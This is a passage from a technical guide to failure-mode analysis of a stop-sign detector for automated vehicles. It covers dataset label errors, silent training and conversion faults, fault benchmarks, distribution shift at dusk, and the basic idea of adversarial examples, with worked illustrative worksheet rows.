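Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on the whole ImageNet set. On the mislabelled images alone, correcting the labels moved the top model down to 29th and moved ResNet-18, the smallest of a common family, from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models reproduce systematic label errors more closely than small ones do. The way the images were selected may explain part of the reversal, because a close relative of ResNet-18 had flagged them and reviewers had agreed with its alternative label.

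### Recent audits of detection datasets

Audits of driving data find more missing boxes than wrong class labels. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. Outside the areas that KITTI's makers had excluded from labelling, they found 228 missing and 156 badly fitting boxes for people at least 25 pixels tall. When they raised the minimum to 40 pixels and required stronger agreement among annotators, the counts fell to 42 missing and 87 badly fitting boxes. An error rate for boxes is therefore hard to interpret without the rules on size and visibility.

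*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to four datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging each object. The table gives errors as a share of the original boxes. The strict count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% support for the class.

| Dataset | Missing, all | Misplaced, all | Wrong class, all | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict |
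|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| KITTI (streets) | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 44.1% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 11.6% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 4.1% |

They conclude that missing boxes are the main problem in all four datasets. That is true of the full count, but in the strict count misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. The KITTI figure of 57.4% also includes objects in the excluded areas.

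On KITTI, the new labels lowered the mean average precision of a detector trained on the original labels from 78.5 to 27.3 points, but raised that of Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, from 29.2 to 39.4. Some of the fall reflects the wider labelling rules, but it is also consistent with the detector having learned to miss the objects that its training labels missed.

Automatic searches find only some of these errors. The best method in the 2026 comparison ranked detections that had no matching labelled box by the detector's confidence. It found 62% of the KITTI errors, and 57% of its alarms were correct. In the 2025 audit, a cheap correction step that asked crowd workers only whether a box contained a pedestrian introduced more errors than it removed. Reviewers also tend to accept suggested labels. Showing annotators a suggested class for kitchen objects in COCO raised that class's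 share of the answers by 16.8 percentage points, although there was no such effect on KITTI.

Reported rates are much lower for traffic-sign datasets. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) gives 0.89% missed signs, most of them very small. In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025), reviewers of a night-time dataset found and added 3.12%. Mapillary's annotators had a clear rule to label every sign whose shorter side exceeds 10 pixels. They also marked partly hidden signs as "occluded", so a team can measure performance on those signs separately.

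### The row for unlabelled hidden signs

Unlike the dataset in the previous row, this one has images of half-covered signs, but annotators left many of the signs without a box because the instructions did not specify how much of a sign must be visible. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes settling such rules before labelling starts.

The occurrence rating is slightly lower than in the previous row because some hidden signs do have boxes. The detection rating is higher on the assumption that the verification team used the same instructions. If that team labelled its images under its own clear rule, a detection rating of 5 would be reasonable and the risk priority number would fall to 180. The ratings are illustrative.

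| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Partly hidden stop signs left without boxes, so training treats them as background |
| Cause: trigger | A branch, snow or a parked lorry hides part of the sign |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Written rule on size and visibility; "occluded" mark; second search for missed signs; independently labelled verification set |
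| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 8; risk priority number 288 |

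## Faults in model design, training code and conversion

Even with good images and correct labels, people can make mistakes when they design the network, write the training code or move the finished model onto the car's computer. Many of these mistakes stop the program with an error message, so developers fix them at once. The worksheet needs to list the silent mistakes, which let the program run but make its outputs worse.

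| Fault | Example in the stop-sign detector | How the output goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong architecture or layer | Early layers shrink the image by a factor of 32 | A sign ten pixels wide fills a third of one cell, so its shape is lost |
| Unsuitable loss function | Every region of the image counts equally | Thousands of background regions outweigh the one with a sign |
| Bad training settings | Learning rate, the size of each change to the weights, is too high | The weights overshoot good values and the loss stays high |
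| Overfitting | Training continues long after the loss on fresh images has begun to rise | The model memorises its training junctions and misses signs elsewhere |
| Preprocessing mismatch | The car delivers colours in a different order from the training images | Red signs reach the network as blue |
| Misuse of a library | Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, stays on in the car | The same image can give a detection once and a miss the next time |
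| Lossy conversion | The car's computer stores values as 8-bit integers | Small differences between scores disappear |

The loss-function fault can let background regions outweigh a missed sign during training. Suppose a detector divides an image into 10,000 regions and gives the only one with a sign a confidence of 0.05, for a loss of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. The other 9,999 regions have a loss of 0.01 each, which adds up to 100, so the missed sign accounts for about 3% of the total. Tiny improvements across the background can then reduce the total loss more than finding the sign would.

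### From swapped colours to a missed sign

A colour image stores three numbers per pixel. OpenCV, a popular image library, loads them with blue first and red last, whereas other Python imaging libraries assume the opposite order, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains. Suppose the developers trained the detector on images with red first, and the car's software uses OpenCV without converting the order. With invented but typical values, the fault spreads as follows:

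1. A pixel on the sign has red 200, green 30 and blue 30. The network receives 30, 30, 200, which is the code for a strong blue.
2. A filter in the first layer responds to red by computing R − ½G − ½B. The correct pixel gives 170, and the swapped one gives −85.
3. The activation function, which the network applies to each filter's output, turns negative values into zero. The later layers therefore get no signal for red.
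4. Those layers still receive the edges of the octagon and its letters. A nearby sign keeps a confidence of 0.8, but a distant one, recognisable mainly by its colour, falls from 0.75 to 0.4.
5. The driving software ignores detections below 0.7, so the distant sign never enters the object database.

Swapping an image's colour channels produces no error message, because the swapped image has the same size and number format as the correct one. In tests on phones, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, found that wrong channel order reduced the accuracy of image classifiers by 7% to 19%, while wrong channel order or wrong scaling of the colour values reduced the mean average precision of detectors by up to 4%. The smaller loss makes the fault more dangerous in one respect, because a detector that drops from 0.94 to 0.90 still meets Hawkins's target, even if most of the new misses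 are distant signs.

Qiu and colleagues trace such faults to poor handovers between the people who train models and those who deploy them. Common networks need different channel orders and value ranges, and the model file often doesn't record either. According to *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), a colour-format mismatch or a hidden resize in the camera's processing can also alter the input, even when the application code hasn't changed. A team should therefore repeat its input checks after a camera software update.

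### From 8-bit storage to the wrong name

Quantisation compresses a model by storing its values with fewer digits. With 8-bit integers, each value has to fit one of 256 levels. Qiu and colleagues give the simplest formula:

level = (value − min) / (max − min) × 255

To find the minimum and maximum, engineers run the model on a set of calibration images. Suppose the scores in the detector's naming stage normally lie between 0 and 6, but one overexposed calibration image produces a 60. The engineers then have to spread the 256 levels over ten times the range:

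| Name | Original score | Level, range 0 to 6 | Level, range 0 to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.04 | 44 | 4 |
| No entry | 0.98 | 42 | 4 |

The two scores are now equal, and the software may take whichever name comes first in its list. If that is "no entry", the vehicle has missed a stop sign that the original model named correctly. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) lists ordering and tie-breaking after the network's last layer, and operations that a platform only partly supports, among the leading reasons why versions of a model give different results on different platforms.

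Average accuracy is a poor test for such changes. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five models with four tools. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision left every decision unchanged. One 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-50 changed 4.07% of the original's decisions on 7,854 images, yet accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114 new ones. Other 8-bit conversions failed so badly that any test would reveal it, and one of them changed 98% of decisions.

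Where accuracy held up, most of the changed decisions were on images where the original model's top two scores were close. For the detector, these would probably be small, dark or half-hidden signs. To catch such changes, Rane picks the 200 spare training images with the smallest gap between the top two scores and compares the model's decisions on them before and after conversion. This check flagged all 40 image-model versions that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, and none of the exact ones. It suits the naming stage, but Rane did not test detectors, so the boxes need a separate check. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that platforms differ on whether to add 1 when they calculate a box's edges, and that mismatches between training and deployment systems lowered detection scores by up to 10.67%.

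### Faults from forums, code and interviews

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, compiled their list from what developers report. They read 1,059 posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow and issues and code changes from the code-hosting site GitHub. All concerned TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, which are frameworks, or software libraries for building networks. Only 149 of these items contained an identifiable fault specific to deep learning. Interviews with ten researchers and ten practitioners added another 226 mentions, and contributed 27 of the final 92 fault types. The types fall into five top-level categories:

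| Category | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Type of network, its structure and layers | Too many layers |
| Tensors and inputs | Shape and format of the arrays of numbers that the network processes | Transposed array |
| Training | Data, preprocessing, settings, loss function and testing | Missing normalisation of the inputs |
| GPU usage | Work on graphics processors | Faulty transfer of data to the processor |
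| API | Calls to the framework's functions | Missing call |

Training is the largest category and includes wrong labels and scarce data, so it overlaps with catalogues of data defects. None of the five categories is devoted to conversion for other hardware. One interviewed developer had a problem much like the colour example. The developer had loaded data with the channel axis in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

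To validate the taxonomy, Humbatova and colleagues asked 21 other developers whether they had met the faults in each of 15 groups. On average, 66% had. Training data problems were the most widely reported, at 95%, and most of those who had met them called them critical and laborious to fix. Missing, redundant or wrong layers were the least reported, at 24%, or five people. The respondents judged each group from a few examples, so a "yes" does not confirm every fault type in the group.

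### Limits of the sample for safety-related systems

The number of times a fault appears depends heavily on where the researchers looked:

| Fault | Posts and code | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tensor shape | 21 | 5 |
| Missing preprocessing | 11 | 22 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |

Forum posts tend to over-represent faults that produce error messages. A wrong shape usually produces a message that a developer can paste into a post, while too little data only makes the model perform poorly. Humbatova and colleagues added to this bias by taking the most-viewed posts and keeping only those with an accepted answer, which favours common problems with known solutions. The forum experts they interviewed agreed that the forum's questions don't fully represent the problems of real projects.

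The taxonomy is good evidence that each fault occurs in real development, so every entry is a fair candidate for the cause column of a safety-related system's worksheet. It can't supply occurrence ratings, because a car maker's reviews may remove many of these faults before release, and developers don't post about faults they haven't noticed. The survey's severity answers don't belong in the severity column either, because they reflect how serious a problem seemed to developers, most of whom may never have worked on anything that could injure someone.

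### Newer frameworks and fine-tuned models

Humbatova and colleagues excluded bugs inside frameworks, but recent studies have examined them in the frameworks behind large language models. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) examined 308 bugs in three frameworks. Familiar causes such as misused functions and configuration errors were common, but splitting the work across many processors also introduced new causes, such as communication errors. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) classified 929 bugs in software that runs finished models, including a quantised model that would not load. Framework bugs can harm a detector even when its own developers made no mistake, so the worksheet should record the framework's version.

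Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a new task, as Hawkins does with the network from the autonomous truck. Developers often freeze the old layers, keeping their weights fixed, and train only a new output layer. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking PyTorch models, includes a case in which the code froze the new layer too, so training could change only the normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network. With this fault, the layer that names the signs in the stop-sign detector would keep its untrained starting weights.

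Developers can expose this fault by training the model repeatedly on one small batch of images, which a healthy model soon learns almost perfectly and a frozen one does not. However, this kind of test could not detect 15 of the 18 silent training errors in another team's collection, including errors in the training loop, the data loading and the framework. Freezing also causes trouble in newer methods such as LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original model stays fixed. *Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (2025) calls such methods prone to failure because they need precise control over which weights change.

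### How realistic the fault benchmarks are

Researchers test debugging tools on fault benchmarks, which are collections of faulty programs with their fixes. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (Zhu, Furth and colleagues, 2025) found 151 such collections for software of all kinds, 14 of them for machine learning. An analyst can't reliably use these collections to estimate how common each fault is, because many of the faults are not what developers originally reported.

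In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2026), an update of their study first released in 2024, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues checked 305 faults from five benchmarks against the original posts and code. They counted a fault as realistic only if the faulty code, the fix and the training data all matched the source and the data were realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions.

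In one typical mismatch, a forum post described a model that recognised handwritten digits with 10% accuracy. Its developer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting that line raised accuracy to 95%. The benchmark's fix also changed two activation functions and the batch size, so a tool could score well by finding faults that the original model did not have.

After dropping the two data conditions for a benchmark of shape errors, Jahangirova and colleagues tried to reproduce 90 faults and succeeded with 49. The benchmarks are also skewed towards small exercises. 84% of the faults come from Stack Overflow, and 52 of the 90 bugs with well-known public datasets use the same set of handwritten digits.

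Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2026), in *AIFaultBench*, cite the 2024 version's figures, 18.5% realistic and 52% reproducible, as a reason for a new collection. Theirs has 770 bugs from 105 projects, of which they reproduced 652 (84.7%). That rate is clearly better, but partly because they favoured reports with enough detail to reproduce the bug. They warn that the shares of each kind of system in the benchmark don't show how common faults are in practice.

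### Fault injection

Engineers can also use a fault list to design experiments. In fault injection, they introduce a fault on purpose and measure its effect. Mutation testing is a form of fault injection in which a program makes many copies of the model, each with one small change. For the entry "wrong labels", the program might mislabel 5% of the stop signs, and for "missing layer", it might delete a layer. To test faults in training, engineers retrain each altered copy and compare it with the original, as in the damaged-label test that Schnitzer and colleagues describe for the driverless train.

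If the altered detector misses many more signs, the team has evidence that the cause leads to the failure mode. If it misses more signs on the road but still passes the team's tests, the detection rating on the worksheet should go up.

Existing mutation tools cover only some of the known faults. In 2019, Humbatova and colleagues found a matching mutation for only six of their 92 fault types. DeepCrime, a later tool with 24 kinds of mutation, could imitate 20% of the 305 benchmark faults that Jahangirova and colleagues examined. The figure is low partly because DeepCrime works only with Keras and has no mutations for shape errors. DeepCrime also makes one change at a time, whereas 38% of the real faults combined several. FMEA likewise considers one failure at a time, so it can miss such combinations.

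Conversion faults can be injected without retraining the model. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) planted them in finished image models and asked an AI agent to find and repair them. One fault flipped the small grids of weights that a network slides over an image. In a detector with an average precision of 0.38, flipping one layer lowered precision by 0.05 or 0.09, while flipping six layers lowered it to 0.08. A worksheet entry such as "weights converted wrongly" therefore covers anything from a slight loss to near-total failure.

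The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones unchanged. It did worse on the detector, repairing seven of 15 cases and declaring both models with a single flipped layer healthy. On the 200 labelled images it had, the drop in performance could have been due to chance. A team that checks a converted detector on a few hundred images could make the same mistake, so it should compare the outputs of the original and converted models image by image.

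### Random hardware faults

The faults above come from people, and every car with the same software has them. A random hardware fault affects one chip at one moment, for example when radiation turns a stored 0 into a 1. The effect depends on which bit flips. For a weight of 0.5 in the usual 32-bit format:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last bit of the fraction | 0.50000006 |
| Sign | −0.5 |
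| Highest bit of the exponent | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The first change is harmless, while the last can dominate every later calculation that uses the weight. Quantisation to 8-bit integers makes scores coarser, but it limits the damage because one flip moves the stored value by at most 128 levels.

Hardware faults also need different controls. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and a checksum reveals whether stored weights have changed since the team approved them. Neither helps against a bad conversion, since a checksum taken afterwards will match the bad weights. A bit error can be both a hardware fault and a design fault, as when it results from a decision to run a chip at low voltage. *SysNoise* cites research on this case.

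### The row for swapped colour channels

The cause is a coding error, so it falls under ISO 26262 and the row has no functional insufficiency. Qiu and colleagues describe a suitable control, in which engineers feed the same picture through the training software and the car's software and compare the two arrays. If the arrays differ but match once the channels of one are reversed, the channel order is wrong. The ratings are illustrative, and the detection rating assumes that the team runs this check on the vehicle's own computer. If the team tested the detector only on the training computer, a rating of 9 would be more realistic and the risk priority number would rise to 324.

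| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: coding error | Car's software delivers blue first; the detector expects red first |
| Cause: trigger | Sign so distant that colour is its main visible feature |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database until the car is close |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Written input format for the model; comparison of training and vehicle input arrays; red test card in front of the camera after each software update |
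| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 3; risk priority number 108 |

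## Inputs that differ from the training data

A detector with correct labels and sound code can still fail on images unlike those in its training set. Let x be a camera image and y the correct answer for it, such as "stop" or "no entry". The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of each pairing of image and answer. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as any difference in P(x,y) between training and use.

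The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) describes which images the camera delivers and how often. P(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given image. P(y) describes how common each answer is, and P(x|y) describes the range of images that each kind of sign produces. If the joint distribution changes, at least one factor in each product must change too. In each of the three standard shifts, one factor changes while its partner stays fixed:

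- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. The car starts to drive more often at dusk. Its camera delivers more dark images, but a dark image of a stop sign still shows a stop sign.
- Prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) does not. The car moves to a town with few stop signs and many "no entry" signs, all of the same designs as before.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. A new specification counts hand-held signs at roadworks as stop signs, so the right answer for those images now differs from the training labels.

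A change in P(y) also changes the best answer for an unclear image. By Bayes' rule,

P(stop|x) / P(no entry|x) = [P(x|stop) / P(x|no entry)] × [P(stop) / P(no entry)]

Suppose a stop sign is three times as likely as a "no entry" sign to appear as a certain red blob from a distance. If the training set has equal numbers of both, the odds are 3 to 1 and the detector learns a confidence of 75% for "stop". In a town with nine "no entry" signs for every stop sign, the odds are 3 × 1/9, or 1 to 3, so the correct confidence is 25%. A detector that still gives 75% will report stop signs that are not there.

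If the team knows the new proportions, it can easily correct this shift by replacing the old ratio of signs with the new one, as Amos Storkey points out in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). He also counts a deliberately balanced training set, like the one Hawkins recommends, as a dataset shift that the developers create themselves.

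### Conflicting names

The 2009 book established "dataset shift" as the general term. Storkey's chapter covers several types, including prior probability shift and covariate shift, a name he credits to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues added concept shift and tried to standardize the vocabulary. They found authors using "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fracture points" for dataset shift in general, and "population drift" for covariate shift. One paper defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), which most authors hold fixed.

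Their paper's formal definition of prior probability shift holds P(x|y) fixed, but its conclusion mistakenly holds P(y|x) fixed. The red blob example supports the formal definition, because the signs look the same as before but the correct confidence falls from 75% to 25%. Tasche (2023) notes that later papers often call prior probability shift "label shift".

The definition of concept drift in ISO/IEC TR 5469 creates another conflict because it requires the inputs to change as well. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put that combination outside their three named types and considered it impossible to solve at the time.

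If a larger share of a traffic-sign classifier's images are taken at dusk than in training, the change has at least three possible names. It is covariate shift if the image x determines the sign type y, as it does for an annotator labelling a photograph. But the physical sign also causes the image, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues allow covariate shift only where x determines y. Where y causes x, they compare P(x|y) instead, so a larger share of dark images of the same signs counts as concept shift. Storkey uses a third name, mixture component shift, when data come from several sources whose proportions change, in this case daylight and dusk.

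The choice of name can lead a team to the wrong remedy. A team that calls the dusk images "concept shift" might relabel them, although their labels are already right. The team also can't always tell from the data which type of shift has occurred. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022), nobody can know in advance whether covariate shift or prior probability shift has occurred, and researchers keep adding new types. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that some cases meet the usual definitions of both. "More driving at dusk" is therefore a better worksheet entry than any formal name.

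### More dusk, same detector

Suppose dusk images make up 2% of the test frames with stop signs and 15% of such frames in the field. The detector misses the sign in 60% of frames at dusk and in 2% of all others. Its overall miss rate is

0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.2% on the test set

0.15 × 60% + 0.85 × 2% = 10.7% in the field

As in the earlier low-sun example, the model meets the 95% requirement on the test mix but fails it on the field mix. The detector fails once dusk frames exceed about 5.2% of the total, which is the solution of 60d + 2(1 − d) = 5, where d is the share of dusk frames. Dusk frames account for 38% of the misses in the test but 84% in the field, so a team that looks only at its test results would underestimate the problem.

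If the team knows how common each kind of input is in the field, it can estimate the field miss rate without a new test. The method, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe for covariate shift, weights each test result by that kind of input's share in the field divided by its share in the test set. Each dusk frame gets a weight of 15%/2%, or 7.5, and each other frame gets 85%/98%, or 0.87. The weighted miss rate is 10.7%.

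The estimate relies on very few images. In a test set of 1,000 stop-sign frames, 20 are at dusk, and the detector misses the sign in 12 of them. A 95% confidence interval for the dusk miss rate then runs from about 39% to 78%, which puts the field miss rate between 7.5% and 13.4%. If several of the 20 frames show the same sign, the uncertainty is greater. If the test set has no dusk frames, weighting cannot help.

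### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

In the dusk example, no single image need be new to the detector. Catalogues also list inputs that are unfamiliar in themselves. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution if it would be very improbable under the training distribution. Four kinds recur, leaving aside images that an attacker has altered:

| Kind of input | Stop-sign example | Likely wrong output | Useful control |
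|---|---|---|---|
| Rare member of a known class | Hand-painted stop sign at a quarry exit | Sign missed or misnamed | More training images of unusual forms |
| Object of an unknown class | Red sign that is not among the 43 classes | False stop sign | A "none of these" answer |
| Image corrupted by weather or sensor | Raindrops on the lens | Sign missed | Tests at several strengths of each corruption |
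| Condition outside the ODD | Heavy snow, in a car meant for snow-free roads | Any | Vehicle stops or hands over to the driver |

Unusual examples of a known class and objects from an unknown class look alike in the field because the detector gets both wrong, but more training images help only with the unusual examples. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which tests traffic-sign recognition on a vehicle's own hardware, makes this distinction. Extra images can help its system recognise unusual versions of the 41 classes of sign it was trained on, but for any other sign it needs a way to answer "unknown".

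The study also shows that different inputs degrade different stages. The system correctly named only 37% of signs with an unusual appearance. On unlit rural roads, the naming stage remained accurate when given a sign, but the detection stage performed poorly, with a mean average precision of 56.6%. For a detector built in stages like Hawkins's, improving the naming stage would therefore do little to help with signs in the dark.

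Arithmetic explains why an unknown sign often gets a confident wrong name. Most classifiers turn their raw scores into confidences with the softmax function:

confidence for class i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

The confidences for the known classes always add up to one. Suppose a red sign that belongs to none of the 43 known classes scores 3 for "stop", 1 for "no entry" and −2 for each of the other 41. The confidence for "stop" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 5.5), or 0.71, just enough to pass a threshold of 0.7. Subtracting 10 from every score, to represent little evidence for any class, leaves the confidence at 0.71. Abrecht and colleagues therefore warn against reading these values as the probability that the model is right.

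When conditions fall outside the ODD, the analyst needs to decide separately which function failed. Abrecht and colleagues use SAE International's definition of the ODD, which includes limits on weather, place and time of day. If the car's ODD excludes heavy snow, the detector is not required to find signs in it. The failure is that the car kept driving, and the row belongs under the function that should have detected the snow.

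The operational design domain (ODD) and the training data can differ. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat an object missing from the training set as outside the intended operating environment. That is too lenient for a safety analysis, because any failure caused by a gap in the training data would then count as outside the ODD. A hand-held stop sign on an ordinary road is inside the ODD even if the training set has no images of one.

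### Recent measurements

ImageNet-C (2019), the standard early benchmark for corrupted images, applies effects such as blur, noise and artificial fog to ordinary photographs at graded strengths. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites ImageNet-C's finding that high accuracy on clean images does not prevent losses on corrupted ones. *VisMoDAl* (2025) quotes the usual formula for corruption robustness, which averages accuracy over all corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. The score therefore depends on an assumed mix of corruptions, like the overall miss rate in the dusk example.

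Recent work on driving uses real weather. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on about 12,400 clear daytime images and tested them on another dataset in bad conditions. The losses are relative to each detector's mean average precision on clear images:

| Condition | Test images | Loss across the five detectors |
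|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% |

The averages count cars, buses, trucks and people equally however many there are, so a few objects can change them a lot. Fog looks harmless partly because the detectors did better on buses, but the foggy images contain only 23 buses. All five detectors did worse on people in fog, by 9% to 13%. At night, the largest losses were for trucks, at 73% to 91%, but there were only 22 trucks. The night losses for cars (22% to 34%) and people (35% to 49%) are more reliable, since the images contain 2,000 cars and 829 people. The clear images come from a different dataset, so the losses include any effect of a change in camera and place.

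None of these percentages is a miss rate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that average precision combines results over many confidence thresholds, whereas a car's detector runs at one. Recall, the share of objects found, is closer to what a worksheet needs. Judging by its recall, YOLO11m, one of the stronger detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, missed 45% of people in clear daylight and 64% at night.

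Darkness does not always make traffic signs harder to find. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* that, in more than 2,500 hours of driving, a system from the chip maker Qualcomm missed 0.67% of signs by day, 0.36% at dusk or dawn and 0.17% at night. They suggest that signs reflect headlights brightly against a dark background, and that slower driving at night gives the system more frames of each sign. The system also uses a laser scanner and tracks signs from frame to frame, so its rates are not comparable with the per-frame miss rate of a camera alone. The 60% in the dusk example is an assumption that a team has to replace with its own measurement.

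Public data exist for that measurement. BDD100K, the source of the clear images that Mahin and colleagues used, includes traffic signs among its classes and has a separate tag for dawn and dusk, according to *Robust Onion* (2026). Other collections may have few images in poor light. *YOLO-LLTS* (2025) reports that night images are only a small part of the training data in CCTSDB2021, a public traffic-sign dataset.

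A change of region can matter as much as the weather. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on signs from 14 European countries. Its average precision was 0.55 on images from the same dataset and 0.38 on Qualcomm's images from more than 60 countries. A model trained on Qualcomm's data reached 0.65 on those images, so their difficulty alone does not explain the lower score. But Qualcomm's dataset is also hundreds of times larger, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from more countries and how much from more data.

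Newer and more general models also have weak points. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with 49 kinds of alteration. On a set of mainly visual questions, the worst alteration lowered the score of each of the nine models in the main comparison by 26 to 34 percentage points. Strong darkening lowered scores by only 1.6 points on average, while a faint blur, like a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1. Enlarging the image by resampling was among the most harmful changes. Of the alterations graded by strength, 64% to 90%, depending on the model, lowered the score by a point or less at low strength.

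This pattern matters for worksheets, although these models are not sign detectors. An analyst who judges a corruption by how bad the picture looks will misjudge which corruptions are risky. A single row for "image corruption" would also combine many harmless effects with a few serious ones, whereas separate rows for blur, darkness and resizing let the analyst rate each one.

### Cause, trigger or failure mode

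Distribution shift appears in different worksheet columns in different lists. Pan, Hong and Xie list drift, shift that develops after deployment, as a failure mode. Hong and colleagues call distribution shift a cause of prediction errors. Under ISO 21448, an unfamiliar input is a triggering condition.

"Dataset does not match field conditions" is a valid failure mode in a process FMEA of data collection. Distribution shift cannot be a failure mode of the trained detector, however, because the detector may still detect a sign that looks unusual.

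The reliability model that Hong and colleagues propose helps to sort out the rest. It adds up the failures from each kind of disruptive event:

λ = Σ λ_j × p_j

Here λ_j, the frequency of events of kind j, depends on the surroundings and corresponds to the trigger. The probability p_j that such an event makes the system fail depends on the system and corresponds to the insufficiency. In the dusk example, 1,000 stop-sign frames in the field give 150 × 0.60 + 850 × 0.02 = 107 misses. Better training lowers the 0.60, and limiting driving at dusk lowers the 150.

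The shift from 2% dusk to 15% belongs in the occurrence rating, because it changes how often the trigger occurs. It does not cause any particular miss, since the detector would treat the same frame in the same way if dusk were rare.

### The row for dusk

The occurrence rating of 7 is based on the field mix. A team that based it on the test set, where dusk is rare, might choose 4, which would give a risk priority number of 108. The detection rating assumes that the team reports the dusk miss rate separately, because the overall test figure of 3.2% does not reveal the problem. One of the controls is a lower confidence threshold at dusk, similar to the thresholds for each weather condition that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* investigates. Lowering the threshold recovers only signs that the detector finds with low confidence, and it causes extra false reports. All ratings are illustrative.

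| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Trained stop-sign detector |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed |
| Cause: insufficiency | Too few training images of stop signs at dusk |
| Cause: trigger | Car approaches a stop sign at dusk |
| Local effect | No stop sign in the object database |
| End effect | Vehicle does not halt in time |
| Controls | Separate miss rate for each level of light; test results weighted by the field mix; lower confidence threshold and lower speed at dusk |
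| Ratings | Severity 9, occurrence 7, detection 3; risk priority number 189 |

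## Adversarial inputs and tampered training data

An attacker may also make the detector fail on purpose. One way is to alter what the camera sees while the car is in use, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign. Security researchers call an input altered to make a model fail an adversarial example. An attacker can also tamper with the training data or the model beforehand, which is called poisoning when it happens during training.

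### Small changes to an input

Let f(x) be the name that a model gives to image x, and suppose that the name is correct. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change, or perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is a limit small enough that the right answer stays the same. One of several measures of size is the largest change to any single value in the image. If colour values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, every value may change by up to 8, and a person would hardly notice. Another measure is the number of changed pixels, which suits stickers because they change a small part of the image a great deal.

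Tiny changes to an input can matter because their effects add up. A colour image of 100 × 100 pixels has 30,000 values. Suppose a slight change to any one value moves the score for "stop" by 0.0001. If all the changes lower the score, it falls by 3. If their directions are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical total is √30,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.02. A detector can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail on a deliberate pattern of the same strength.

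An attacker on a real road cannot edit pixels and has to make a physical change that works from different distances and angles and in different light. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, add that object detectors are harder to fool than image classifiers, because the attack has to succeed in many candidate boxes of different sizes. Their report, NIST AI 100-2, is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks.

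### Poisoned data and models

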